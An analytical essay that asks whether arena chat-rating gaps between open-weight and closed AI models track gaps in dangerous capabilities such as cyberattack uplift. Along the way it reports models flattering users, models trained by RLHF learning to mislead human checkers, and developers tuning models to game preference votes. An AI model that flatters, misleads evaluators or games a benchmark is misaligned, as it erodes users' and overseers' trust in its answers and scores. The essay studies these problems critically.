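# Do chat-preference rating gaps between open and closed AI models track gaps in dangerous capability?

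## What does it mean to say that open models have nearly caught up?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. It learns by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through an interface it controls, such as a chat site. The best-known models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

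"Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source". In *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper on how developers should release advanced models, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but can't rebuild it. In Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires.

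For safety, access to the weights matters most. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, repair its safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls) when someone gets around them, cut off particular users, or withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) stresses that an open release gives up these options permanently, because users can remove the safeguards and copy the files to private machines that nobody monitors. So it matters how capable open-weight models are and how far they trail closed ones.

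### The gap on the arena

One much-quoted answer comes from an arena, a public website where a visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response. From many thousands of votes, the site computes a rating for each model, in points on a scale similar to chess's Elo ratings. The difference between two models' ratings, the rating gap, predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other. The best-known site is Arena (formerly LMArena), which has separate leaderboards for text, web development, images and other uses. The text leaderboard, Text Arena, is headed "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" On November 22, 2026, it ranked 428 models from 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

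The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses these ratings to compare open and closed models. In May 2023 the best closed model, an early GPT-4, led the best open-weight one, Vicuna-13B, by 174 points. By August 2024, after releases such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the lead had shrunk to 7 points. New closed models then widened it again, and by March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 1,503, was 49 points ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5, at 1,454.

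The Stanford researchers also express each gap as a percentage: 15.2% in 2023, 0.5% in 2024 and, for 2026, 3.4% in the chapter's text but 3.3% in its list of highlights. This small mismatch probably arises because the 49-point gap is 3.4% of the open model's rating and 3.3% of the closed model's. More seriously, a percentage of a rating makes sense only if zero points means zero ability, and the arena scale has no such zero.

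The survey uses these figures to support claims of convergence. The top four companies are now within 25 points of each other, compared with about 97 a year earlier, and the chapter's overview describes capability as "no longer a clear differentiator". But the survey's wording fits the numbers only loosely. It says the gap between America and China "has effectively closed", though America leads by 39 points, and that the gap between closed and open models "reopened", with closed models ahead by 49. The gap with China had also widened, from 5 points in February 2025, so the contrast reflects partly a 10-point difference and partly how the survey chose to describe each gap.

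The same researchers caution that voters may prefer answers that aren't correct, and that the order, length or style of answers can sway them. Two items below the open-closed percentage, the chapter's highlights cite outside research suggesting that some companies climb the rankings partly by adapting to the platform. Stanford HAI recommends reading arena ratings as "a complementary view rather than an absolute score". The chapter draws no conclusion about danger from the small gap, though other people do.

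The gap on the text board was about as small in late November 2026. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's boards from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. The highest Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had 1,488, and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,483. On the board for front-end coding (building websites and their interfaces), Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leader by 139 points. IT之家 warns against comparing scores across boards, and adds that the ratings reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability. The gap of a few dozen points on the text board therefore describes users' preferences in everyday chat.

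Other analysts measure the gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to match earlier scores of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this count and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A lag does not translate directly into a difference in ability, because the same lag means a larger difference when closed models are improving quickly than when they have stalled.

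### Dangerous capability and uplift

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the AI system escaped control. The abilities at issue here are carrying out cyberattacks, working autonomously for long periods and helping with biological weapons. Most of what people ask chatbots on an arena is unrelated to these abilities.

Evaluators can look for such an ability in the model alone or in a person who uses the model. To test the model alone, they might give it some tools and a target computer system and record whether it breaks in without help. To test a person using the model, they measure uplift, which is how much better the person performs a harmful task with the model than without it. These two kinds of test can give different results. A model that fails to finish an attack by itself may still save an expert weeks of work. Conversely, a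 model that answers every biology question on a test may do little for a novice who cannot handle the laboratory steps.

The security writer Tom Uren draws this distinction for cyberattacks in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He concedes that attackers cannot simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign automatically, but says expert users already find flaws and work through attacks faster with one. Uren also describes a case that the security firm OALABS Research reconstructed from a hacker's own files. The hacker got into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His prompts were often vague, and the models did much of the technical work. That looks like large uplift to someone of modest skill, but a single case has no comparison group, so nobody knows what he would have managed with ordinary hacking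 tools. Uren also claims that the hacker could now do as well with the open-weight Qwen 3.6, but this is a judgement, not a test result.

### From a small gap to a claim about danger

Claims of general parity between open and closed models are easy to find, and some rely on arena ratings. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited the model's places on two Arena boards as evidence that it had reached the top tier of global AI. A Mozilla chapter headed "Open models caught up on capability and price" draws on Arena's front-end board and several other indexes, but also lists areas, such as professional knowledge work, where closed models keep a clear edge.

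Lambert (2026), who builds open models and is among their keenest advocates, argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the story of open models catching up is overblown. Every four to six months, on Lambert's account, a new open release prompts claims that the gap has never been smaller, while the real lag stays at about six months. Lambert's criticism is of a composite benchmark index, not the arena, but it applies to any single number, because an average can hide a very large difference between two models on one test, and policymakers will use the average anyway.

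Getting from a rating to a claim about danger takes a further move. Written out in full, the reasoning has three steps, and together they make up what can be called the parity inference:

1. The rating gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model is small.
2. Therefore the two models have similar capability in general.
3. Therefore they have similar dangerous capability.

Inferring dangerous capability from chat ratings requires two assumptions. The first is that votes on chat answers track what models can do in general, including on work that voters never see. The second is that dangerous skills, such as breaking into a network, vary with general capability. Either assumption could hold while the other fails.

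People who accept parity draw opposite conclusions from it. Some find it reassuring because if a new open-weight model is about as able as models that people can already use, releasing it adds little risk and blocking it would achieve little. The closest published example is *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary against an American ban on Chinese models. It argues that a ban would not reduce the cybersecurity threat because "everyone else in the world could still access them". This argument rests on the models' availability, so it would work just as well if Kimi K3 were far behind the best closed models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

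Others find parity alarming because, if closed frontier models are dangerous and open-weight models match them, anyone can already get a dangerous model. Uren comes closest to this view, arguing that open-weight models "have closed the gap with frontier models" far enough to be extremely useful for offensive hacking, and that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Uren concludes that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on defending their systems. The evidence is the hacking case and a safety evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, which did well on structured cyber tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Being useful for hacking is a weaker claim than parity, since a model can be well behind the best and still help a criminal.

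More official sources also reason, in a milder form, from a narrowing gap to a growing risk. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by the expert panel that Yoshua Bengio chairs, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and treats that lag as changing the risks. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel begin their case for better safeguards by saying that open-weight performance trails by "about 15%".

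Published arguments that start from arena ratings and end with a conclusion about danger are hard to find. Axios infers general capability from the ratings, while writers on danger mostly start from a general claim that the gap has closed or is closing. Someone who reads both can combine them without noticing and draw a conclusion about danger from the ratings.

Models with similar capabilities can still pose different risks because their safeguards differ. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. The closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers could not complete the cyber benchmark on it. An open-weight model could therefore be more dangerous in practice than a somewhat more capable closed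 model.

Suppose open models trail closed ones by much more in dangerous capability than in chat ratings. People who infer from similar ratings that today's open-weight models are as dangerous as the closed frontier would then be overstating the danger. Those who infer that the next open-weight release will change little would be understating it, because a model that really did match the frontier would make available dangerous capabilities that current open-weight models lack.

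Whether the inference holds depends on two easily confused questions. The first is whether models with higher arena ratings also tend to have more dangerous capability. Arena's own leaderboards give some reason to doubt this. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth for everyday chat, one point below the much older Claude Opus 4.6, but first for both front-end coding and agent work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The second question is whether a small difference in rating means a small difference in dangerous capability. Answering yes to the first would not settle the second. If the higher-rated of two models 40 points apart broke into 60 of 100 test systems and the other into 15, the ratings would put them in the right order but would not show how large the difference in capability was.

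## How is an arena rating computed, and what does a small gap mean?

A Text Arena rating combines many thousands of users' choices between pairs of answers. Nobody checks the answers against a key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which uses the site's former name, explains that users compare answers instead of scoring them because different people would score the same answer by different standards.

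### From votes to ratings

Visitors can keep messaging the two unnamed models for as long as they like before voting. They can then choose either model, call a tie or mark both answers as bad, and the site reveals the names only after they vote. The study *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena's votes partly because hiding the names stops people from judging a model by its reputation. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count, and the site draws a new pair after every vote.

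In its early days, Arena favoured pairs of models with similar strength, because close contests take more votes to settle. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it gives each public model a roughly equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments, and corrects for uneven sampling when it calculates the ratings.

That calculation uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a single number, R, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

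$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. The 10 and the 400 only set the size of a point, so that the ratings look like chess ratings.

The formula makes a strong assumption by giving each model only one number. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A must lead C by 200, and voters should prefer A to C 76% of the time. The formula can't account for a model C that generally loses to B but does well against A because it is good at exactly what A is bad at. Chiang and colleagues knew that real votes might not fit the formula, so they chose error estimates that stay valid when it is wrong. In that case, a rating is only the best one-number summary of more complicated voting results.

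A computer finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable, a procedure called maximum-likelihood fitting. If there are only two models and A beats B in 570 of 1,000 battles, the fitted gap is 49 points, which predicts a 57% win rate for A. With hundreds of models, the computer solves for all the ratings at once, so two models that have never faced each other still get comparable ratings through shared opponents. A tie can count as half a win for each model.

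The fit also gives less weight to votes from pairs that the site shows often, so that those pairs don't dominate the ratings. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study of several rating systems, which found that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Arena says its reweighting keeps the ratings unbiased however it chooses the pairs. Reweighting answers part of the objection, but it can't remove the noise from a new model's small number of votes.

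### How precise the ratings are

Each rating comes with an interval that reflects this noise. One way to compute it, called the bootstrap, is to draw many new sets of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refit the ratings to each set to see how much they move. Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with a formula called the sandwich estimate and preferred the formula, which gave narrower intervals in large samples. The site's published code kept using the bootstrap until LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software now behind all the leaderboards, replaced it with a direct calculation.

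Arena turns the intervals into a rank spread, the best and worst positions a model could plausibly hold. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. In one small category in December 2025, the top model, from Baidu, had only 179 votes. Its rating was 1,503 ± 47, and its rank spread ran from 1st to 38th.

As a rough rule, the 95% interval on a model's rating is plus or minus about 680 points divided by the square root of its number of votes, if the model mostly meets opponents near its own strength. A model with 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list it, therefore has an uncertainty of more than 20 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 18,500 votes. The main text board has 9.2 million votes spread over 428 models, so the average model's rating has an uncertainty of three or four points either way. A 49-point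 gap on that board is far too large to be sampling error, but it is still hard to know what the gap measures.

### The change of May 2026

Arena has also changed which chats produce votes. It has long let people chat directly with a model of their choice, but those chats used to produce none. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and on May 12 it started counting the results, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It planned over the following month to add the votes collected since March.

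In the new votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been chatting with. Arena corrected for these biases by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry formula. The fit then estimates the effect of each bias separately from the models' ratings. Arena already used the same technique to adjust for answers' style.

The change also altered the mix of prompts. Battles that begin in direct chats include the earlier conversation, and Arena found that they more often involve longer and harder requests, coding and instruction-following. None of them end in ties, because Arena discards a battle if the user skips the vote.

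Dropping ties can widen a gap even if people's opinions don't change. Suppose that in 100 battles A wins 40, B wins 26 and voters call 34 a tie. If a tie counts as half a win for each model, A scores 57% and leads by 49 points. If those 34 voters skip instead, A wins 40 of 66 battles and leads by 75 points. Direct chats supply only some of the votes, so the real effect must be smaller, and Arena expected scores to shift only slightly. But the 49-point lead of closed models in Stanford's survey dates from March 2026, before the change, and the lead of about 39 points in late November comes after it, so part of the difference could come from the method.

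### What a gap predicts

The formula converts any rating gap into a win rate. The first, third and fifth rows below show the gaps Stanford's survey reported between the best closed and best open-weight models. The gaps in the second and fourth rows come from the March 2026 company ratings that Stanford HAI listed.

| Rating gap | Win rate of the higher-rated model | Where the gap occurred |
|---|---|---|
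| 7 points | 51% | Best closed over best open-weight model, August 2024 |
| 22 points | 53% | Anthropic over OpenAI, March 2026 |
| 49 points | 57% | Best closed over best open-weight model, March 2026 |
| 79 points | 61% | Anthropic over DeepSeek, March 2026 |
| 174 points | 73% | Best closed over best open-weight model, May 2023 |

When the gap between two models is small, every seven rating points add about one percentage point to the higher-rated model's expected share of votes. The best closed model leads the best open-weight one by 49 points, so voters comparing the two would pick the open-weight model's answer 43 times in 100. That share is a fair measure of how close the two are as everyday chatbots.

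A rating gap has no meaning as a percentage, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding the same number to every rating would change the percentages but none of the predictions. Arena's statisticians Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that they multiply the fitted numbers and add 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, which they call "a purely cosmetic transformation".

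The two models behind Stanford's figure of 3.4% are rated 1,503 and 1,454. Adding another 1,000 to every rating on the board would leave the gap at 49 points and the predicted win rate at 57%, but the gap would fall to 2.0% of the lower rating. Subtracting 1,000 from the original ratings would raise it to 10.8%. All three scales give the same predicted win rates, so no fact about the models can determine which percentage is right. The fall in Stanford's figure from 15.2% to 3.4% does reflect a real narrowing, from a 73% win rate to a 57% one, but it does not mean that open models now have 96.6% of the ability of closed ones.

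The win rate also doesn't measure how much better one answer is than the other. A vote for a slightly clearer answer counts as much as a vote for working code over broken code. If A's answers were always slightly better and voters always noticed, A would win every battle and its rating lead would have no upper limit. So a large gap can come from a small but consistent difference in quality. A small gap can also come from a large difference that rarely shows, which matters more for the parity inference.

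### How easy prompts compress a gap

Many requests are too easy to separate two good models. Both can suggest a film or rewrite an email, and the vote between them is close to a coin flip. Say that a share *q* of prompts does separate the models, that A wins a fraction *p* of those, and that the rest are coin flips. Then A's overall win rate is

$$W = 0.5(1 - q) + qp$$

In a hypothetical example, models A and B each win half the time on 90% of prompts, and A wins 90% of the time on the other 10%. A's overall win rate is 0.45 + 0.09, or 54%, which corresponds to a gap of 28 points. That would make the two models look about as close on the leaderboard as any of the leading companies' models. On the prompts that separate them, though, A's 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of 382 points.

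The same formula also works in reverse, starting from a published gap. A 49-point lead could mean that A wins 57% of the time on every kind of prompt. It could also mean that A leads by 100 points on half the prompts, or by about 300 on a fifth of them, and the models are even on the rest. The share of prompts that separate the models must be at least about 14%, because with a smaller share A could not lead by 49 points even if it won every one of them.

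That ceiling is low for rare abilities. If 1% of prompts call for some skill, a model that wins every one of them gains at most about 3.5 points over an otherwise equal rival, even if no other model has that skill.

Ratings can even rank the more capable model lower. If voters in the first example slightly preferred B on the easy prompts, 55 to 45, perhaps for its tone, A would win 49.5% overall and rank just below B, even though it would still win nine in ten of the harder prompts.

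Prompts that are too hard have the same effect as prompts that are too easy, because when both models fail, the voter presses "both are bad" and neither gains on the other. Prompts on which the voter can't tell which answer is right also have this effect. Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students re-judge a sample of 160 battles blind, checking facts with a search engine. Ordinary users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, while the students preferred it 89% and 87% of the time. That widens the rating gap from about 250 points to between 330 and 370. Users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to GPT-3.5-Turbo 76% of the time, and the students preferred it 83% and 89% of the time. The sample is small and the models are old, but careful checking widened the gap for both students and both pairs of models.

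### What people ask, and whether harder prompts widen the gap

How much compression affects the real leaderboard depends on what people type. Chiang and colleagues sorted the early prompts into 600 topics and found that the largest made up only 1% of the total. Prompts averaged 95 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and conversations averaged 1.3 turns. Chiang and colleagues expected users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that prompts typed into a chat page might not reflect professional or specialised use.

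"Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference" also tested whether some topics separate models more than others. GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, then a leading open-weight model, answered 30 prompts from each of several topics, and another AI model judged the answers. The last column of the table converts the win rates into rating points.

| Topic | GPT-4's win rate | Share of all prompts | Equivalent gap |
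|---|---|---|---|
| Programming a game in Python | 96.7% | 0.2% | 585 points |
| Multi-threading in C/C++ | 86.7% | 0.3% | 325 points |
| Database queries | 73.3% | 0.2% | 176 points |
| Writing poetry | 66.7% | 1.1% | 120 points |
| Planning a trip | 58.3% | 0.4% | 58 points |
| Recommending films | 53.3% | 0.2% | 23 points |

With 30 prompts per topic, the individual figures are rough, and one more loss would have cut the highest by over 120 points. But the overall pattern is too strong to be noise. The same two models were nearly equal on some kinds of request and far apart on others, and a single rating averages over those differences.

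Arena has since added categories for more demanding prompts, starting with Hard Prompts, which selects requests that meet several criteria, such as needing domain knowledge or problem-solving. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that the small open-weight Llama-3-8B-Instruct performed about as well as an early GPT-4 on English prompts overall but ranked much lower on the hard ones. Similarly, Chiang and colleagues had earlier built a test from challenging user prompts, and it showed a wider gap between closed models and the best open-weight ones than an older benchmark did.

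By November 2026 that pattern had disappeared, at least near the top of the Arena leaderboard. If anything, the gaps were smaller on prompts where easy requests should have compressed them least. Kimi K3 trailed the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by 39 points on all prompts and 31 on hard prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trailed by 69 points overall and 67 on hard prompts. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 21 points in the software and IT category, less than half its overall deficit of 44.

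If Kimi K3 is 31 points behind on hard prompts and 39 behind overall, it must be further behind on easier prompts, by roughly 46 points. This is evidence against the simplest version of the compression story, in which easy chat hides a large lead that any harder question would expose. Open-weight models may have become good at the kind of hard question that people ask a chatbot.

But the "hard" category is broad. Hard prompts accounted for 4.5 million of the 9.2 million votes (48%), software and IT questions for a third, and creative writing for 16% (1.5 million on Arena's count). One prompt can belong to several categories. Most hard prompts could still be ones that two strong models handle equally well. Voters may also struggle to judge the harder answers, which would make their votes closer to random. We can't use the ratings to tell these explanations apart.

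One comparison suggests that the form of a task affects the rating gap as much as its subject does. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by 139 points on the front-end coding board, where it would be expected to lose 69% of matchups. On software questions in chat, it trails by only 21 points and would be expected to lose 53%.

A stricter prompt filter can reverse a small gap. In November 2025 Arena introduced an Expert category, which selects prompts for depth of reasoning and specificity. It then included 5.5% of all prompts, compared with about a third for Hard Prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on general and expert prompts, using data from December 1, 2025. On general prompts, xAI's Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by five points, 1,465 to 1,460. On expert prompts, Claude led Grok by 105 points, 1,545 to 1,440, which implies a 65% win rate for Claude.

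Both of those models are closed, so the example shows that small gaps can hide larger ones, but not that open-weight models are the ones that fall behind. LMArena reports how much each model's rating rose or fell from general to expert prompts. Each leaderboard's zero point is arbitrary, so these changes are meaningful only when compared between models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points, the most of any model. The thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which writes out its reasoning before answering, gained 64. DeepSeek's V3.1 generation gained 12 to 14, and Google's open-weight Gemma models lost between 33 and 70.

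Every one of these open-weight models fell further behind Claude on expert prompts, Qwen3 by 21 points and the weakest Gemma by 155. But Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained ground on Grok 4.1, which lost 25 points. Whether the gap between open and closed models widens on expert questions therefore depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. For a question about the most dangerous model available, the natural comparison is with whichever model is best at the hard material, and on these figures open-weight models trail that model by more on expert prompts than on the general board.

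Expert prompts, however, have little effect on the general rating. They make up 5.5% of the total, so a 105-point lead on them adds about six points overall, and winning every one would add only 19. Arena has no category for breaking into computer networks or planning laboratory work. If such requests are even rarer than expert prompts, a model's skill at them could change enormously while its rating moved by less than the margin of error.

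## What besides capability moves the votes?

Voters react to length, layout, tone and refusals, so two equally correct answers can get very different numbers of votes. Developers can also learn what voters like and tune their models to it. These influences distort the comparison between open-weight and closed models only when they help one side more than the other.

### Length, layout and tone

In August 2024 the group that then ran the site wanted to know why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds features of the two answers to the rating formula:

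$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

Each β is a model's strength. The four z terms measure how much longer A's answer is than B's and how many more lists, headings and bold phrases it has. Each γ measures how much voters reward the corresponding feature. The length term starts from the difference in length divided by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a short answer than in a long one. With these terms in the fit, a wordy model gets no credit for votes that its wordiness explains.

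Length mattered far more than layout. Its coefficient was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. On the arena's scale, a typical advantage in length (one standard deviation) corresponded to about 43 points, roughly the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models today. With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The open-weight Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and moved only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts in LMSYS's table, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially.

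Arena's text board now applies style control by default, so the November 2026 gaps already include it. The table compares four companies' best open-weight models with Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the default board from mid-November and on the version without style control from late October.

| Open-weight model | Points behind Gemini 4 Argon, no style control | Points behind, with style control |
|---|---|---|
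| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 35 | 42 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 51 | 35 |
| Z.ai's best model | 52 | 40 |
| DeepSeek's best model | 62 | 47 |

The three weeks between the two boards probably explain little of the change, because Kimi K3's unadjusted rating had moved only three points since Arena's September board. Style control brings three of the four models 12 to 16 points closer to Google's model and moves Xiaomi's 7 points further away. The best open-weight model is 35 points behind with or without style control, but a different model ranks best in each case.

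Style control has the opposite effect when the comparison is with OpenAI, another closed developer. One OpenAI model trailed Kimi K3 by 18 points before style control and by 2 after. A second OpenAI model gained 65 points relative to Gemini 4 Argon, far more than the gap between open and closed models. Style therefore differs more between individual developers than between open-weight and closed models, and correcting for it has no consistent effect on the gap between the two groups.

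Style control can also remove real quality from the ratings by treating it as style. For example, LMSYS notes that explaining the reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better. Answer lengths weren't assigned at random, so the votes can't be used to separate the effect of style from that of quality.

The adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only the features it counts. Arena later had an AI model label the tone of each chatbot's replies. Very enthusiastic replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points, and neutral replies lost to every other tone except the mildly negative. The 64% doesn't isolate the effect of tone, since the enthusiastic models may also have given better answers. Adding tone and emoji to the fit lowered the ratings of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4, and raised Claude 3.7's.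 Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that also adjusts for loading time, which depends partly on whose servers run the model.

### Flattery and confident mistakes

Agreeing with the user may also win votes, but it is harder to count than bold text. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened other signals that held flattery in check. A trial with a small share of users had looked favourable, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The episode didn't involve arena votes, but it shows that people can prefer a model in brief use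 that its developer later judges to be worse.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analyzed a large set of human choices between pairs of answers. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the strongest predictors of which answer people chose. People also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed their misconception to one that corrected it.

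Confident wrong answers can also mislead voters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. After training, the models were no more accurate, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

Flattery has no obvious effect on the rating gap between open and closed models, because any developer can train for it, deliberately or not. Mistakes that voters miss help whichever model makes more of them, so they probably shrink the gap if open-weight models are the weaker ones. Careful fact-checking of early arena battles widened the stronger model's lead.

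### Refusals

Voters also punish models for declining a request. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 arena battles and separated ethical refusals from those where the model lacked a technical ability. Ethical refusals won much less often than either technical refusals or ordinary answers. The penalty was smaller when the request was plainly sensitive, such as one for illegal content, and when the model explained its refusal in detail. LMSYS had mentioned refusal wording as a possible feature for style control, but did not include it among the four it used.

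If, for illustration, a closed model refuses 2% of prompts that its open-weight rival answers, and loses all of those battles when it would otherwise have won half, its overall win rate falls by one percentage point. That lowers its rating by about seven points, a noticeable part of a 39-point gap.

If closed models refuse more often, refusals make the capability gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that the closed model does refuse more in at least some pairs, although arena prompts are far milder than the ones in those tests. The distortion is worst on the requests closest to dangerous capability. A model that could write a working exploit but refuses will lose the vote to a less capable model that tries and produces something mediocre.

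### Private testing and tuning for the arena

Before releasing a model, a developer can enter it on the arena under a code name to see how it scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data covering about two million battles and identified hidden models by asking each one who had made it. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main board. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has open-weight models on the site.

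Testing many variants of a model and publishing only the highest-rated one inflates its rating. Even if the variants are equally good, some will get higher ratings by chance, and the developer will pick one of those. The size of this effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the process. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another about 50 points from twenty. Arena replied that the result depended on the spread the researchers chose for the simulated ratings. It calculated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and shrinks as new votes arrive.

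Ordinary sampling error would produce roughly Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a rating's standard error is about six points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good variants should score a little over two standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Singh and colleagues also ran a real trial in which two identical copies of a Cohere model finished 17 points apart, at 1,052 and 1,069. Arena pointed out that this difference is within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model finished 38 points apart, with nine other models between them, but their margins of error also overlap.

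When the variants differ, the gain lasts. Arena regards this as a benefit, reasoning that any lasting boost must come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. But on an arena, the "best" model is the one voters prefer, and developers can make a model more appealing to voters without improving much else.

The clearest example is Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high arena rating for the new model, but the version that earned the rating was not the one people could download. The arena's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Mark Zuckerberg later said, in an interview Willison also quotes, that the released version had no such tuning and therefore ranked lower.

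Comparing both versions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a rough estimate of the difference between them. The tuned version rates 6 points above Gemini in an example published by LMArena, and the released version rates 130 points below it on Arena's board without style control. The two versions are therefore about 136 points apart, more than three times the current gap between the best closed and open-weight models. Nobody published a full comparison of the two versions' abilities, so some of the difference could reflect ability, but Meta and LMArena both attribute it to tuning for preference.

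Developers can also train on what arena users ask. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model three times with different shares of arena data. With none, it won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on a set of difficult arena prompts. With 30% arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. The full improvement equals about 200 rating points. Meanwhile, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

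Arena objects that the test used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't show what would happen with live human votes. That is a fair objection about the size of the effect, but the experiment is still good evidence that a model can get much better at arena-style requests without becoming more knowledgeable. Live prompts also repeat. In the same researchers' data, 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

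Closed developers received more of this data. Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of it through their models' battles, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena puts the share of open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% total of those last two figures, so the two sides agree on the split but disagree about the reason. Arena says that it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that large companies happened to have more of those models.

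Hosting added to the imbalance, because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask for at most 20% of the data. The arena had also retired 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, and the retired models' ratings are based on older prompts. Retirement hardly affects the newest models, which determine the gap at the top.

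Most of these practices favoured closed developers, so they would make the gap look wider than it is. Llama 4 was a large exception, because tuning briefly made an open-weight family look much closer to the frontier than its downloadable model was. The large Chinese developers also serve their own models and could use the same methods as Google or Meta.

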